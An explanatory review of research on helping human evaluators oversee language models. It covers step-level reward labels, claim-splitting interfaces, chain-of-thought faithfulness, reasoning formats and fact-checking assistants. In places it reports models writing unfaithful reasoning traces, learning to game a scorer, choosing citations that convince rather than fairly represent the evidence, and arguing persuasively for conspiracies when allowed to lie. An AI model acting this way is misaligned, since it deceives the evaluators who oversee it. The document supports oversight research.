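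On the training problems, two evaluators agreed on the first mistake 92% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.915. (Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.) When the final answer was right and evaluators judged whether the reasoning was sound, they still agreed 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.34, because two people who pass nearly everything will usually agree by chance. So people were good at finding where a failed solution went wrong, but much less consistent at spotting flaws in solutions that looked successful, and oversight often depends on spotting those flaws.

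Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used much more data and harder problems in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Evaluators saw the problem, the correct final answer and the model's solution. They could mark each step as positive (correct and useful), negative (wrong or unreasonable) or neutral (ambiguous, such as a valid step that was a poor idea). They did not see a reference solution, because it might have biased them towards one approach.

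In an early version, evaluators chose among several possible next steps at each point. The options were repetitive, and people spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions. The researchers switched to complete solutions and ended the task at the first negative mark. Stopping there saves time and means evaluators don't have to judge later steps. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that it is unclear what "correct" means after the first error, since step 6 may follow perfectly from a mistaken step 5.

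The researchers also chose to show people solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each, so people's labels were likely to improve it. The researchers retrained it repeatedly, picking new solutions each time, and finished with about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. In a simulation where a large reward model replaced the evaluators, choosing solutions in a similar way made each label about as useful as 2.6 ordinary ones.

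To score a solution, the finished reward model multiplied together its estimates that each step was correct:

$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

When a solution's score is the product of its step scores, a single bad step can greatly lower the score of a long solution. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82, but if one of them drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25.

When this reward model picked the best of many solutions, it got 78.2% of 500 test problems right. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, it got 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step labels. In a smaller experiment with identical solutions, training on step labels still gave better results, but the large reward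 model supplied those labels, not people.

Both teams tested which kind of label trains a better reward model, using problems where a program could check the final answer. Neither tested whether people judge more accurately when they go step by step. Lightman and colleagues also gave evaluators the correct answer, which is often unavailable in real oversight.

### Who labels the steps now

People now mark only a small share of the steps used in training, mainly because marking is expensive. A common substitute is to have a model finish the solution many times from a given step. If 15 of 20 attempts reach the known answer, the step gets a score of 0.75. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) argues that this score measures whether a step is useful rather than correct. A model can recover from a wrong step, and *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats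 such self-correction as a source of inflated scores.

If someone can translate the steps into formal logic, proof-checking software avoids this problem. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) labels steps with this kind of software, and *LeanPRM* (2026) uses labels from the proof checker Lean to train a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary language. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the trained step-scorer with programmed checks, on the grounds that a model can learn to game a scorer.

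People still audit automatic step labels, but often only in small samples. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), people checked 450 automatic labels and corrected 46. For *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models that search for documents before answering, the research team checked 50 attempts and agreed with 84% of the AI's step labels. A separate audit by a stronger AI found high agreement on answers (kappa 0.82), moderate agreement on searches (0.52) and almost none beyond chance on reasoning steps (0.12). The question for reasoning steps was whether they added "new useful information", which is largely a matter of opinion. Designers would probably get more consistent labels by asking whether a step is correct and asking about its usefulness separately.

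### Comparing two answers claim by claim

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applied splitting to the outputs shown on the standard RLHF screen. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) compares DxHF with two earlier interfaces for judging language models, both of which show only complete texts.

DxHF starts with the ordinary view and a "decompose" button. Clicking it moves the two answers to the sides of the screen and shows two lists of claims between them. GPT-4 writes the claims, with instructions to put one piece of information in each and keep to the original wording. Another model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for relevance to the conversation, and the interface shows less relevant claims in paler grey. Claims stay in their original order unless the evaluator sorts them by relevance. A line labelled with a keyword connects each pair of similar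 claims across the two answers, and hovering over one claim highlights its match.

The main experiment had 160 participants, all native English speakers. Each compared five pairs of answers with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side screen, and the order of the two screens varied. Accuracy was 61.6% with the ordinary screen and 66.3% with DxHF, both low given that random guessing would score 50%. Among the 138 participants who did not give the top certainty rating, the gain was 6.4 points, compared with 4.7 overall. This fits the idea that splitting helps most when people are unsure which answer is better.

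DxHF added an average of 18 seconds per comparison. Over 100,000 comparisons, that is 500 hours of paid work, and the same money might do more good if spent on extra evaluators. Some participants found the additional information distracting on simple questions, which is a good reason to show the claims only when an evaluator clicks a button.

A smaller experiment with 36 people tried to find out which features mattered. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the links and about 63% without the relevance shading. With only 108 judgements per version, those gaps are about one and four judgements, so they are very weak evidence.

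The bigger weakness is that Shi and colleagues counted a choice as accurate if it matched the answer people had preferred in a public dataset collected by Anthropic. Suppose that in two of ten pairs, most people preferred an answer with a convincing false claim. An evaluator who catches both errors and picks the other answer each time would score at most 80%, while one who misses both could score 100%. So the experiment can't show whether DxHF helps people find errors that most readers miss, which is the main reason to split an answer. It may well show that people read more carefully with DxHF, since careless choices would lower agreement with almost any standard.

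The test material was also narrow. It consisted of ten pairs of general-interest answers of similar length, and the researchers had removed questions that needed specialist knowledge. A stronger test would have experts identify the false claims in the answers beforehand, then record whether evaluators found them.

The relevance shading could also cause over-reliance. If the model scores the paragraph's one false claim, about Wren's street plan, as a side issue, that claim turns pale grey. Shi and colleagues kept the full text available partly to guard against this kind of bias. They also say that DxHF doesn't suit judgements of tone, style or coherence. One participant warned that it is easy to analyse the claims without reading the text as a whole.

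### Splitting the request

Sometimes evaluators have trouble before there is any output to check, because they can't say exactly what they want. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* splits the person's intention into a tree of small decisions. For example, when someone types "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform", the system draws up a tree with five main branches, such as core functions and business rules. At each end point of the tree, it asks multiple-choice or ranking questions, and the person can also reply that they don't care or don't know. The system summarises the answers, revises the rest of the tree to fit them, and then writes a detailed requirements document for the website.

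The researchers tested this on 37 invented requests. For each one, a language model had written a target document based on a real website. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that could see the target, simulated the users. Another language model scored each finished document by the share of the target's requirements it met.

| Model writing the document | No questions | Ordinary chat | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
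| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The headline result is a 54% improvement for Gemini, whose score rose from 0.359 with ordinary chat to 0.554 with the tree. Ordinary chat had made Gemini's documents worse than asking no questions at all, and the tree's improvement over asking none was 19%. For Claude, the tree's improvement over chat was only 9%. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version, *Steering LLMs to Assist Humans via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, gives the 54% figure without mentioning that the users were simulated.

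There is much less evidence from people. The researchers hired one non-expert, who worked through ten cases with GPT-5. Scores rose as that person answered more questions, but the researchers didn't compare this with ordinary chat. They also checked the simulated user against human annotators on 272 single replies. It matched the annotators 67.7% of the time, and they matched each other 72.2% of the time. These rates are fairly close, but single replies don't reveal how people behave after forty questions, when they may be tired or bored.

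One of the published sessions with the real user suggests that multiple-choice questions, though easy to answer, also make it easy to accept a default without thinking. The task was to specify a tool for monitoring website speed, and the system offered a recommended option for each question. In one round, the person replied "recommended" to two of the three questions. The finished document left out the programming interface and the command-line tool that the target called for. The researchers warn that the system can amplify an early misunderstanding, because each answer shapes the questions that follow.

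## Showing the model's written reasoning

A reasoning trace that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer may still help an evaluator find errors, because a wrong sum is worth catching whether or not the model relied on it. Even a perfectly accurate trace is no use to an evaluator who stops reading after a few pages.

### Whether the trace reflects how the model got its answer

Researchers call a trace faithful if it gives the real reasons for the model's answer. To test this, they often ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time adding a hint such as "an expert thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, a faithful trace should mention the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this kind of test on 12 models that anyone can download. When a hint changed the answer, the share of traces that acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model.

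A keyword count in the same study found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. So the explanation in the answer is a poor substitute for the trace. Mainstream products nonetheless often show users only the answer, according to *When the Chain Breaks* (2026).

Some critics of the hint test, cited in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), suggest that a trace may omit a hint because it is incomplete, not because the reasons it gives are false. But models also write unfaithful traces when nobody has planted a hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes models that answer yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?" and give reasoning for each answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models trained to write long traces were more faithful than others on ordinary questions,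 but still not entirely faithful.

A model's written reasoning seems to reflect its internal state more closely on harder questions. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained small classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. On fairly easy questions, the classifiers could often do this near the start of the trace, long before another AI could work out the answer from the text. The answer was in effect already determined while the text still read as if it were undecided. On graduate-level science questions, the gap was much smaller, especially for DeepSeek-R1. This is moderately good news for oversight, because evaluators need traces most on hard questions.

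Even so, people are bad at working out from a trace what influenced the model. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, removed one sentence at a time from traces and recorded whether this changed a later sentence. They asked 80 people to pick which of four sentences had caused the change when removed. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. In one case, the influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", which most readers would skip as filler.

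AI judges have similar trouble. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had a model restart its reasoning many times from each point in a trace to measure how each step changed its chance of reaching its eventual answer. In one geometry solution, two almost identical steps had the model wondering whether it had made a mistake. One had no effect on that chance, while the other raised it from about 52% to 94%. AI judges that read only the text identified influential steps far less well than they could have.

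Designers can therefore reasonably ask evaluators whether the steps are correct and whether they are enough to support the conclusion, but shouldn't ask them how the model arrived at its answer.

### Six formats for the same problem

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested which format of reasoning makes errors easiest to find. They had GPT-5 solve problems in six ways:

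- a direct answer, with no request for reasoning
- plain steps, prompted by "let's think step by step"
- sampled solutions, where the model makes five attempts and takes the majority answer
- a plan, followed by the solution
- sub-questions, answered in order
- a general template for that type of problem, followed by its application

The problems were school arithmetic, factual questions that combine several pieces of information, and logic puzzles. The researchers kept only the 27 of 140 problems that GPT-5 answered correctly in every format, so that a wrong answer in one format couldn't skew the comparison. They planted a single error, either a miscalculation or a false premise, in each of 42 traces based on nine of these problems. The 50 participants, recruited in university classes, each searched for errors in one problem shown in all six formats, some with an error and some without.

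| Format | Noticed the planted error | Picked the right step | False alarms | Voted most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 96.2% | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plain steps | 91.7% | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Sampled solutions | 93.5% | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 95.8% | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Sub-questions | 92.3% | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Template | 96.3% | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

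People noticed nearly every error in every format, so the formats differ mainly in the next two columns. With plain steps, 21 of the 22 people who named a step named the right one, compared with 12 of 21 for the planned format. The figures for picking the right step exclude people who answered "I cannot determine", although that answer counted as noticing the error. A plan and its solution present the same reasoning twice, which may make it harder to say where an error began.

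The false-alarm figures are much weaker evidence. There were 2 false alarms in 26 judgements with plain steps and 5 in 26 with the planned format, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The design may also partly explain the high detection rates. Someone who has read five versions of a solution has a good chance of noticing that the sixth is different, but a real evaluator usually sees only one version.

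Participants also rated plain steps highest for ease of understanding (4.12 out of 5) and for willingness to rely on the reasoning (4.04), though more reliance isn't necessarily good.

Lim and colleagues emphasise that people preferred the structured formats, but the overall vote was nearly tied, with 13 votes for the planned format and 11 each for sub-questions and plain steps. When asked which format best helped them evaluate a solution critically, 16 people chose sub-questions and 6 chose plain steps, although sub-questions had the highest false-alarm rate.

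In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) kept the content of the reasoning the same and changed only how the screen presented it. Their 125 students checked solutions to school maths problems and had to point out the faulty step. They found it 66.1% of the time with ordinary text, 79.3% with colour-coded steps they could click through beside a summary of the problem, 80.1% with a layout like computer code, and 85.2% with a diagram linking each quantity to the ones it came from.

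Accuracy at judging whether a solution was correct, the study's headline measure, ranged from 73.5% with ordinary text to 85.6% with the diagram. These figures are harder to interpret because nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who always answered "incorrect" would have scored 90%. Each person saw only one correct solution, so the experiment also provides very little evidence about false alarms.

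The two studies are compatible because Lim and colleagues changed the text itself by asking the model for a plan or sub-questions, whereas Zhou and colleagues only made existing steps easier to follow.

### Which errors readers miss

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, ran a larger experiment in which each of 800 crowdworkers saw only one trace. The trace came with a picture and a short description of a social situation, and ended with a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. It was either clean or had one type of flaw: a missing step, a contradiction, or an invented detail. The researchers also varied the wording from hedged ("might", "perhaps") to neutral to confident ("clearly", "without doubt").

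Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7. A verdict counted as "right" if it matched the label in the public dataset the situations came from.

| Trace | Reported an error | When the verdict was right | When the verdict was wrong | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4% | 27% | 3.23 |
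| Missing step | 39.4% | 31% | 48% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% | 2.22 |

About 60% of people who saw a reasoning trace with a missing step reported no error. Omissions were also the most common flaw in unaltered traces from six AI models, according to an AI judge whose labels people spot-checked.

Confident wording also made people less likely to report errors. They reported an error in 50.4% of hedged traces, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, and the drop was largest for missing steps. Average trust was 2.70 for both neutral and confident wording, so here too a trust questionnaire would have missed the effect. The error-report percentages appear to include clean traces, however, since the rate for flawed traces alone averaged about 58%. Some of the reports that confident wording prevented may therefore have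 been false alarms.

People who agreed with the verdict were less likely to report an error. One likely reason is that readers who already accept a conclusion have little motive to test each step if the steps sound plausible, while readers who reject it expect a fault and look for one. Spotting an error can also make people agree less with the verdict. Park and colleagues avoid claiming that agreement causes inattention.

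The two verdict columns help here, because the researchers, not the participants, decided which verdict each person saw. A wrong verdict raised error reports for every kind of trace, including clean ones. The gap between clean traces and those with a missing step was 27 points when the verdict was right and 21 when it was wrong. So disagreement seems to have made people more suspicious without making them better at telling sound reasoning from flawed. (In fairness to them, a reader who sees a wrong moral verdict can reasonably suspect that the reasoning behind it contains a mistake.)

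A wrong answer that matches what the evaluator already believes is a problem for training, because the evaluator is then least likely to check the reasoning.

### Why a missing step is easy to overlook

Suppose someone gives a model a bus timetable and asks whether she can take the bus to the airport on Sunday for a 9:00 flight. The model writes this trace and tells her that she can:

1. Bag drop closes 45 minutes before departure, at 8:15.
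2. The number 12 bus leaves the station at 7:20.
3. The journey takes 40 minutes, so she would arrive at 8:00.
4. That is 15 minutes before bag drop closes, so the bus works.

The arithmetic is correct, and the timetable lists a 7:20 bus. But that bus runs only from Monday to Saturday, and the first Sunday bus leaves at 8:20. The trace has no step that checks the day.

A reader will probably fill in the missing step without noticing. People leave out whatever seems obvious in conversation, so when a friend recommends the 7:20 bus on Sunday, we assume they have checked the Sunday timetable. The reader makes the same assumption about the model. Park and colleagues suggest this kind of explanation for their result, and note that some of the steps they removed may have seemed too obvious to state.

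Other errors can be found by checking what the trace says. If step 3 gave the arrival time as 8:30, it would contradict step 4. If the trace mentioned an express service that isn't in the timetable, a reader could look it up and find nothing. To catch the missing step, the reader has to look beyond the four lines and work out that the conclusion depends on a bus that runs that day, leaves at that time and arrives early enough.

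The evaluator can't settle this from the text alone either. If the 7:20 did run on Sundays, the model could have written the same four lines, and they would be a good short answer. The evaluator has to notice the gap and then check the timetable.

### What to change on the screen

The safest default is to ask the model for plain steps, number them, and lay them out so they are easier to follow. A team that prefers plans or sub-questions should check that its evaluators can still find errors in them.

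A program could also remove words such as "clearly" and "without doubt" before the trace reaches the evaluator. It should probably keep real hedges, since they may point to a weak step.

To catch omissions, the interface can prompt evaluators to identify anything the conclusion depends on that no step establishes. Park and colleagues tried a similar idea on an AI judge. The judge caught 31% of missing steps when asked only whether the reasoning contained an error, and 79% when its instructions defined the three types of flaw. It wrongly flagged 20% of clean traces in both cases. When told to look specifically for missing premises, it caught 90% but wrongly flagged half of the clean traces.

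They did not test this on people, who might react the same way. Almost any argument has unstated premises, and an evaluator who must name one will find one, so the question needs to allow the answer "nothing important".

The studies behind these recommendations used planted errors, and their participants were students or crowdworkers rather than professional evaluators. The only ground truth for Park and colleagues' moral situations is also what the dataset's annotators agreed on.

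These experiments probably differ most from real use in the length of the reasoning traces. Lim and colleagues' traces averaged 3.8 steps. Du and colleagues found that even a small model in its reasoning mode wrote hundreds of steps for a maths problem, and sometimes more than a thousand. An evaluator who spent ten seconds on each step would need 50 minutes to read 300 of them.

An obvious solution is to show evaluators a summary. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), 100 people each rated one of four kinds of trace, and they rated DeepSeek-R1's raw traces harder to follow than the summaries. The study did not test whether anyone could find errors. A summary also leaves out most of the steps, so an evaluator who notices a gap can't tell whether the model skipped a step or the summary omits it. Linking each line of the summary to the matching passage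 in the full trace would at least let the evaluator check.

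## Showing evidence, explanations or verdicts from an assistant

An evaluator who can't judge a model's answer from its reasoning may be able to check it against a source. If a model claims that a bus runs on Sundays, the evaluator can check the timetable without following the model's reasoning. An AI system can find the right page for the evaluator, and it can also explain what the page means or say that the answer is correct. In most of the experiments below, these explanations and verdicts helped evaluators avoid some of their own mistakes but led them to repeat more of the AI's.

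### Answers that come with sources

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. The model could save passages as it browsed, then wrote an answer that cited them. Contractors compared pairs of these answers, and the researchers trained a reward model on their choices.

Evaluators were given the passages because researching every answer independently would have been slow, and people would have disagreed about what they found. Evaluators were therefore instructed to judge whether each claim was supported, meaning that a reliable reference backed it up or that it was common knowledge. They could rate how trustworthy each source was, mark individual claims for support and relevance, and compare the answers on several points before giving an overall verdict. A comparison took about ten minutes, and two evaluators agreed 73%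 of the time. Training used only the overall verdict. Adding the detailed marks did not significantly improve the reward model.

DeepMind's GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), reduced the evaluator's job further by attaching one short quotation to each answer. The software restricted quotations to text that appeared word for word in the source, so the model couldn't invent them. Evaluators marked whether the answer was a reasonable reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The best versions passed both tests on 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that asked for explanations. When the system declined to answer the 30% of questions where its reward model gave the lowest scores, these figures rose above 90% and 80%.

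### What a quotation can't settle

Menick and colleagues then tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. Evaluators marked 59.3% of its answers as plausible and supported. When evaluators judged the same answers without the quotations, but with lists of correct and incorrect answers for comparison, only 22.2% counted as true and informative.

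One question was what drinking Red Bull gives you. The model answered "wings" and quoted a page containing the company's slogan. The quotation was genuine, and it supports the answer if you take the slogan literally. Evaluators' comments suggest that they knew such answers weren't true but marked them as supported anyway. Requiring a quotation also tends to favour claims that someone has written down, which made a true answer difficult here because web pages are unlikely to state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings.

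WebGPT did better on the same questions, with 54% of its answers true and informative. The instructions to its evaluators stressed trustworthy sources, which may have helped, though the two systems differed in many other ways.

An accurate quotation from a good source can also mislead. Menick and colleagues give the example of a model that cites one study without mentioning several others that failed to replicate it, so the evaluator sees only a respectable source that supports the answer. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure rewards this, because the model does best by choosing references that evaluators will find convincing, whether or not they represent the evidence fairly. WebGPT tended to accept whatever a question assumed, which they saw as an early sign of the problem. They also warn that citations make wrong answers look more authoritative.

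In both systems, the model being judged chose the evidence. A separate assistant has less incentive to choose evidence that favors the answer, provided the assistant's training doesn't reward it when the evaluator approves the answer. It can still make mistakes, and the later experiments mostly test how people handle them.

### Sending only the uncertain items to people

The most detailed study of such an assistant is by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025). They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label served as ground truth. Bridgers, one of the lead researchers, explained in the 2024 talk *Scalable Oversight* that the team chose fact-checking because people already find it hard and because its ground truth is more objective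 than a judgement of preference or quality.

The assistant, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, checks a sentence in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into factual claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence on each claim.
3. It selects quotations, which software checks against the search results.
4. It explains what the evidence implies about each claim.
5. It gives a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

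To measure the assistant's confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded outputs that broke the formatting rules, which left about 33 per sentence on average. The most common verdict became the assistant's answer, and the share of outputs that agreed with it became the confidence score. If 40 outputs remained and 24 judged the sentence accurate, the answer would be "accurate" with a confidence of 24/40, or 0.6. With only two possible verdicts, the score always lies between 0.5 and 1. The assistant was right more often when its score was higher, so the score was a fairly good guide to whether the answer was correct.

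Across all the sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual evaluators 75.1%, even though the evaluators could search the web. But the evaluators' accuracy fell less than the AI's on sentences where the AI was unsure. Jain and colleagues therefore accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and used the evaluators' verdicts for the other 280 sentences.

| Who judged the 280 uncertain sentences | Accuracy on those 280 | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
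|---|---|---|
| The AI | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| People without assistance, majority vote | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| People shown the assistant's evidence, majority vote | 84.5% | 91.3% |

The overall gains look small because people judged only about 15% of the sentences. Still, going from 87.7% to 91.3% removes more than a quarter of the errors.

The researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences they reported results on, so the figures probably overstate the benefit slightly. Other thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the benefit doesn't depend on choosing exactly 0.62.

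A bigger limitation is that routing by confidence doesn't catch the AI's confident mistakes. These figures imply that the AI was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences that no person judged, which is roughly three-quarters of the errors left in the best version of the system. A team that uses this method should also send people a random sample of the confident verdicts, or it won't notice if confident mistakes become more common.

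### Ten displays of the same fact-check

Because the assistant's output came in separate parts, Jain and colleagues could show some parts and hide others. They ran ten versions of the task, each with a separate group of about 72 people. One group worked unaided, and the others saw some of the assistant's output, with warnings in several places that it could be misleading.

On the 280 uncertain sentences, people who saw search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time. The paper gives unaided accuracy as 69.3% in one place and 67.3% in another, so the gain was either four or six percentage points. No other display produced a statistically significant improvement. This one had a p-value of 0.023, but when nine displays are compared with one baseline, chance alone could produce at least one result this strong as often as one time in five.

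The differences between displays are clearer when the sentences are split by whether the assistant's overall verdict was correct. The same split applies to displays that hid the verdict. Unaided evaluators scored 71.3% on sentences where the verdict was right and 61.5% where it was wrong. The table compares each display with those scores.

| What evaluators saw | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
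|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Search results and quotations | Better (79.3%) | No clear difference (64.0%) |
| The same plus reasoning, with or without a confidence score | Better | No clear difference |
| Overall verdict only | Better | No clear difference |
| Overall verdict and confidence score | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | Better (86%) | Worse |
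| Quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence score | Better (84%) | Worse |
| Two opposed outputs | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Showing reasoning and a verdict together helped evaluators most when the assistant was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. In some of the "no clear difference" entries in the last column, people shown only reasoning or only a verdict did somewhat worse than unaided evaluators, and at least one of those drops narrowly missed statistical significance.

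The two opposed outputs each argued for a different verdict, as in a one-round debate. People may have ignored them. This display had twice as much text as the next longest, and nobody had trained the assistant to argue both sides.

The good result for quotations has two possible explanations. People may have read the evidence critically and not been fooled when it was bad. Or the evidence may often have been good even when the verdict was bad, because the assistant had found the right page but drawn the wrong conclusion, and someone who saw only the page could still draw the right one. Jain and colleagues point out that their data can't separate these explanations, because they classified the sentences by the final verdict, not by the quality of the evidence. This matters because an assistant that found misleading pages could do much more harm with the same display.

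The researchers also offered some groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. The bonus didn't significantly raise overall accuracy, and people who saw reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them. People were slower with every display than unaided, and slowest with the plain search results.

### What changed with practice

The 91.3% figure came from a separate wave of the study. Jain and colleagues needed more judgements per sentence to take majority votes, so they reopened the evidence display to everyone who had taken part before. The comparison figure of 89.3% came from the first wave, when the evaluators were new, so some of the two-point gain could be due to practice.

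A final wave suggests that most of it was. By then, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%, probably because of practice, though weaker evaluators may also have dropped out. With the same routing rule and majority votes, the system reached 90.3% with unaided people and 90.5% with people who had evidence.

The fullest display, which showed the assistant's reasoning, verdicts and confidence score, now lowered individuals' scores on the 280 uncertain sentences, from 74.1% unaided to 70.0%.

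Professional evaluators are probably more like the people in the last wave than those in the first. A company that tested the evidence display on new recruits would see a clear benefit, and might then keep paying for it for years after it stopped helping. Routing, by contrast, still beat both people and the AI alone in the final wave.

### The same trade-off in earlier experiments

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had found much the same pattern with different material in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be deceptive, though half were true. Some participants saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia. Others saw a short explanation that GPT-3.5 generated from the same paragraphs, and its verdicts were correct 78% of the time.

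| What people saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

People were about as accurate overall with the explanation (74%) as with the paragraphs (73%), and they took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But they did worse than guessing when the explanation was wrong, which a team comparing only overall accuracy and time would miss. Showing the paragraphs along with the explanation eliminated the time savings, and people were still only 43% accurate when the explanation was wrong, though that figure is very uncertain because only 16 people used each display.

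With these numbers, the accuracy formula gives a tie between the two displays when the assistant is right about 70% of the time. Explanations do better above that rate and paragraphs do better below it. This may partly explain the DeepMind results, because routing had selected sentences on which the assistant was right only 60.5% of the time, and explanations are most likely to hurt when the assistant is often wrong. The display that works best across a whole dataset may therefore not be the best one for the items routed to people.

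Participants told Si and colleagues that explanations looked convincing when they quoted the paragraphs, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Participants who noticed that an explanation was wrong most often did so because it contradicted itself. In one case, GPT-3.5 labeled as false a claim about where a man died and was buried, then gave details that confirmed it. Newer models presumably contradict themselves less often, so their wrong explanations may be harder to catch.

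Recent models can argue well for false conclusions. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Across several frontier models, they found no consistent advantage for the truth. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative than those who heard the case against it. A correction afterwards reversed the effect. The participants were talking with a model that was trying to persuade them, not checking answers for pay, but an evaluator who reads a fluent wrong explanation is in a somewhat similar position.

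The DeepMind study and Si and colleagues' experiment both dealt with facts that people could look up. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations on judgements that people make by reading and thinking. Its 1,626 participants decided whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people.

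On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%, but people who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence scored 89%. When the words behind the recommendation were also highlighted, people scored 88%. None of the explanations, including those written by human experts, significantly improved accuracy over showing only the recommendation and confidence in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommendation made people more likely to accept it whether it was right or wrong. This didn't happen with the book reviews, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes there for themselves.

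Bansal and colleagues also tried a display that added an argument for the runner-up answer only when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy didn't significantly improve. Doubting the AI could help them only if they could also find the right answer.

Confidence scores seem to have worked well in this experiment and badly in DeepMind's. One difference is that Bansal and colleagues told participants after every item whether their answer was right, so participants could learn how far to trust the AI. Evaluators rarely get such feedback, because they are being paid to supply the correct answer themselves.

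### Whether easier checking explains the results

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that some displays help and most don't because an explanation is useful for a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check the AI's answer.

In their main example, an AI says that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, you can either trust the AI or solve the maze yourself. If the AI draws the route, you can check in a few seconds whether the line crosses a wall, which is faster than solving the maze.

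Whether highlighted text is enough to check an AI's answer depends on the question. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source saying that he was born in Ulm is enough. But suppose an AI says that a film review is positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The praise is real, but the review later calls the film terrible. You have to read the whole review to find that out, as you would have without the AI.

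Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from published experiments by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In the five where it did, people and AI together beat either alone. In the other 24, the pair either didn't beat both or did equally well without the explanation. Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were published, so knowing the results could have influenced it. One of the five successes is Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment, in which people questioned a chatbot. When Recchia and colleagues re-examined the transcripts, they found signs that participants may not have checked much.

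The DeepMind study is a fairer test of the theory because it came later, and the theory explains much of what it found. Selected quotations, which are quick to check, helped evaluators, but raw search results, which take a long time to read, didn't. Practised evaluators could probably find good sources quickly by themselves, so the quotations saved them little work.

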